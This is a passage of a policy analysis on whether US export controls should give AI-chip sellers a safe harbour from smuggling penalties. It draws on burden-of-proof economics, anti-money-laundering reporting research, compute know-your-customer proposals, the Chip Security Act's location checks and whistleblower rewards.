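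The law could use a closed list of warning signs for the safe harbour and keep the open-ended test for everyone else. Protection would end if the seller came across a listed sign and did not resolve it in writing before shipping, or if it actually knew the truth. Some clever frauds would get past the list, but that may be acceptable in exchange for certainty, as long as BIS can add new signs for future sales.

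### Who proves what

Hay and Spier's *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997) treats the burden of proof as a way to save money on litigation. In their model, both sides know the truth, but proving it to a court costs money. The side with the burden spends that money only if the evidence supports it, and otherwise gives up. When assigning the burden, the law should therefore consider each side's cost of proof and how often each side is likely to be right.

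The seller should have to prove that it made the check, because that costs much less than making BIS prove that it didn't. Suppose BIS accuses 100 sellers, 80 of whom did visit the site. Each of the 80 can prove its visit for $2,000 by producing the visit report, while BIS would have to spend $200,000 to prove that a visit never happened. Putting the burden on sellers would cost the 80 a total of $160,000, whereas putting it on BIS would cost BIS $4 million to prove its case against the other 20.

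BIS, however, should have to prove what a seller knew. Suppose that 90 of the 100 sellers were deceived. A seller might need to search every mailbox in the company to prove its ignorance, at a cost of $500,000, while BIS might find one incriminating email for $100,000. It would then cost $45 million for the 90 deceived sellers to prove their ignorance, but $1 million for BIS to prove that the other 10 knew. The November 2026 rule instead presumes that a supplier had knowledge if it ships after a data centre withholds information. This presumption is easier to defend than a general one because the supplier can avoid it by not shipping.

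*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) conflicts with part of this. It finds that the burden of proof gives people the strongest incentive before any lawsuit when it falls on the party whose conduct is not in question. On that view, BIS should have to prove that the seller skipped the visit. The problem appears in the example, where a careful seller must pay for proof as well as for the visit, but the $2,000 for proof is small beside the $100,000 for the visit. The objection matters much more for knowledge, where Hay and Spier's reasoning already puts the burden on BIS.

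### Notice after discovery

A company that learns of a diversion should have to report it to keep its protection. It is hard to decide when the reporting deadline should start to run and how much suspicion should trigger the duty to report. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that must report suspicious transactions and pay fines if they miss money laundering. In the model, if the fines are too high, banks report transactions that they hardly suspect, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter.

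Heavy fines for failing to report suspicious customers can greatly reduce the number of fronts an agency finds. Suppose companies have 1,000 customers, ten of them fronts, and the agency can investigate 20 reports a month. If companies report only the 20 customers they seriously suspect, and eight of those are fronts, the agency finds all eight. If heavy fines make them report 300 customers, including all ten fronts, and the reports look alike, the agency will find fewer than one on average.

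Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks need not have this result. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. A fine for a missed case punishes only that failure, while inspectors can examine how the bank decides what to report.

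For chips, the duty to report could begin with specific events, such as a manufacturer's message that a serial number belongs elsewhere, a failed audit or a customer's refusal to show the servers. A deadline of ten working days would give a small company time to find a lawyer. Unlike the defence rule on counterfeits, the law should not withdraw all protection because a notice is one day late. Removing a share of the protection for each week of delay would still give companies a reason to report after the deadline.

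### Expiry and small firms

A site visit proves where servers were on one day. If protection for the original sale lasted for ever, neither the distributor nor the buyer would have a reason to check again. A seller that no longer controls the goods can reasonably ask for permanent protection for that sale, but it should need a fresh check before it sells the customer more servers or repairs the old ones. A year seems a reasonable time for a check to remain valid. The list of qualifying checks needs regular review, since smugglers will study it.

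Small firms have the opposite problem from the large distributor in the example. A reseller with only $2 million in assets cannot lose more than that, whatever the penalty. With a 30 percent chance of detection, its expected cost for the $30 million order is $30,000 with no check, $28,000 with the paper check and $103,000 with the site visit. It will choose the paper check even if the site visit qualifies for a safe harbour.

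Making audits cheaper for small firms would be better than exempting them, since an exemption would make them the obvious route for smugglers. If five sellers shared one audit of a data centre at $20,000 each, the small reseller's expected cost would be $23,000, and it would choose the audit even without a safe harbour. An approved auditor would need to be independent of the data centre and liable for false reports.

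### Know-your-customer checks for rented compute

Egan and Heim's scheme is the most detailed early proposal for checks by cloud providers. The checks would apply once a customer's use passed a threshold, initially set near the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4. They measure use in total operations, which a provider can work out from billed chip-hours without seeing the customer's data.

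The November 2026 rule instead counts the computing power available at one time. At full speed, the customer renting 800 H100s for a weekend would perform about 0.14 trillion trillion operations, less than 1 percent of the roughly 20 trillion trillion that outside estimates give for GPT-4. The customer renting 700 for three years would perform about 65 trillion trillion. Egan and Heim's measure would cover the three-year customer but not the weekend one. However, a provider may not know the total until the customer has used much of it, so Egan and Heim want providers to start the checks as a customer approaches the threshold.

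Providers would collect company records and the identities of directors and beneficial owners, check them against government registries, and ask what the computing is for and whether it will be sub-let. They would watch for changes in use, keep records of customers they accepted and refused, and report high-risk customers to the government. Signs of risk include unclear funding, internet addresses in a country of concern and a request for far more computing than leading models need. The list does not give providers immunity for carrying out these duties.

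Egan and Heim draw lessons from banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the authorities fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which reports increased sharply. Banks' experience with split transactions suggests that customers would divide training runs among several providers. Providers could catch this by sharing information, but US antitrust law may restrict that, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. Banking also shows that compliance can be expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, though Egan and Heim expect the cost for compute to be much lower because few customers would reach the threshold.

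The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The bill would strengthen the legal basis for regulating compute rentals, but only where the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act began as a bill to make exported chips verify their location, and the Senate text published by the U.S. Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require this. A later version, in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, allows a year and accepts more methods. A "chip security mechanism" may be a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site, a location check using signals from a trusted server, or another method that the department finds reliable. It may also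 be a periodic attestation, but only from an American-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips, from that company's subsidiary, or from another company that the department considers reliable.

The bill's provisions are close to the list of qualifying checks that a safe harbour needs. Its rules for chips that fail to respond are also sensible. Companies might have to report these chips, but the department must allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The department may not use the bill to require a kill switch or changes to hardware. It would also review the methods regularly, including what it would cost smugglers to defeat them at scale.

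The amendment does not protect a company that used an approved mechanism and was still deceived. Violations would fall under the existing export control penalties. The closest it comes to a reward is that the department may recommend looser controls on the countries that can receive chips with such mechanisms. One extra clause could create a safe harbour by exempting a seller from fines if its chips had passed a recent check, unless the seller knew of the diversion.

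The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, American Compass reports. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and includes provisions on remote access. The Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, and they have passed one every year for half a century.

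Nvidia has moved in the same direction. On 30 November it said that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The hosting company in the example would probably have to install it.

Supporters and critics disagree mainly about whether location-verification tools work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* praises the bill for leaving the method to chipmakers. Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* expects tracking to let exporters show they act responsibly without slowing sales. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal does not match how companies build, deploy and move chips. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location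 Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that critics compare it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for a back door in encrypted communications. The comparison seems exaggerated because a timing signal reveals far less than a back door, though any new software in a data centre can have flaws.

A more practical worry is the number of false alarms. If two million chips were abroad and one in 500 failed to answer in a given month, BIS could receive 4,000 reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add work for the equivalent of ten full-time staff, which would mean 400 reports a month for each of them. That is the kind of flood Takáts described, so the time allowed for repairs matters a great deal.

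### Rewards for whistleblowers

The $30 million example suggests that raising the chance of detection would do more against smuggling than any change to the safe harbour. Smuggling usually needs warehouse workers, drivers and accountants, and rewards could tempt some of them to report it. *Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) draws on American experience to examine rewards for people who report serious failures by banks.

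The Senate passed a similar scheme for chips, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, in May 2026. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, protect them from retaliation and require BIS to open an investigation into a credible report within 60 days. If a $60 million fine were collected in full, the informant would receive $6 million to $18 million. The bill will lapse unless the House passes it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Until a similar bill becomes law, informants must use existing routes, such as the Justice Department's pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*.

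Safe harbours can conflict with rewards for informants, because an informant is paid only if someone pays a fine. If a safe harbour protects the distributor and the smuggler has no money left, the informant gets nothing. Congress could let the fund pay a fixed minimum for information that leads to the recovery of chips.

### The case against a safe harbour

The main objection to a safe harbour is that companies will do only the required checks and stop using their own judgement. In the $30 million example, this happens with a check of paperwork, and the safe harbour multiplies diversion by six. Site visits can fail in the same way, since an auditor who has to count servers may count replicas without checking whether they are real.

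Supporters can reply that strict liability also produces box-ticking if sellers rarely pay a penalty. When the detection rate is 2 percent, the distributor checks only the papers whether or not there is a safe harbour. The objection is therefore convincing when a safe harbour protects weak checks, but much less so when it protects strong checks that the law already requires.

Critics also fear that a safe harbour would let chips reach China with no company held responsible. A reseller, a distributor and a server maker might each receive the same forged end-user statement, and each be protected for having read it. In the example, three independent paper checks would catch 78 percent of false buyers, but three readings of one convincing forgery might catch only 40 percent.

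A safe harbour could protect each company only on the basis of evidence it gathered itself. The server maker would match serial numbers, the distributor would visit the site and the reseller would check who was paying. This would not satisfy someone who thinks a company that profits from a diverted sale should always pay something. Legislators could address that concern by making a protected seller hand over its profit on the sale, but this would weaken the incentive to report.

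### The case for a safe harbour

Without protection, careful sellers may refuse honest customers. A distributor that makes the site visit on every $30 million order still has a 0.15 percent chance of a penalty on each. If it fills 100 such orders a year, it has about a 14 percent chance of at least one $60 million penalty in the first year and about a 53 percent chance within five years. Because it has no better check available, it can only raise its prices or stop selling in places where false buyers are common, which hurts the 95 percent of customers who are genuine.

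Banks have reacted to money-laundering rules by closing the accounts of money-transfer firms and charities that cost more to vet than they brought in. Louis Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* sets out the theory that the risk of a mistaken penalty discourages harmless as well as harmful behaviour, so rules on proof have to balance deterring harm against discouraging harmless activity.

Opponents can answer that these figures are based on 30 percent detection, and that the authorities have rarely fined deceived sellers. At 2 percent detection, the distributor's risk over five years falls to about 5 percent. Smugglers obtained tens of thousands of chips, which does not suggest that sellers were too frightened to sell. But the November rule and the bills in Congress are meant to raise the risk, and if they do, the argument for protection will become stronger.

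A safe harbour for site visits would not help a genuine start-up that wants one $300,000 server, because no distributor will spend $100,000 to check the company. That customer needs a cheap check that is hard to fake. Nvidia's software is an obvious candidate because it is free, but a distributor that relies on it today has no legal protection if the software is wrong.
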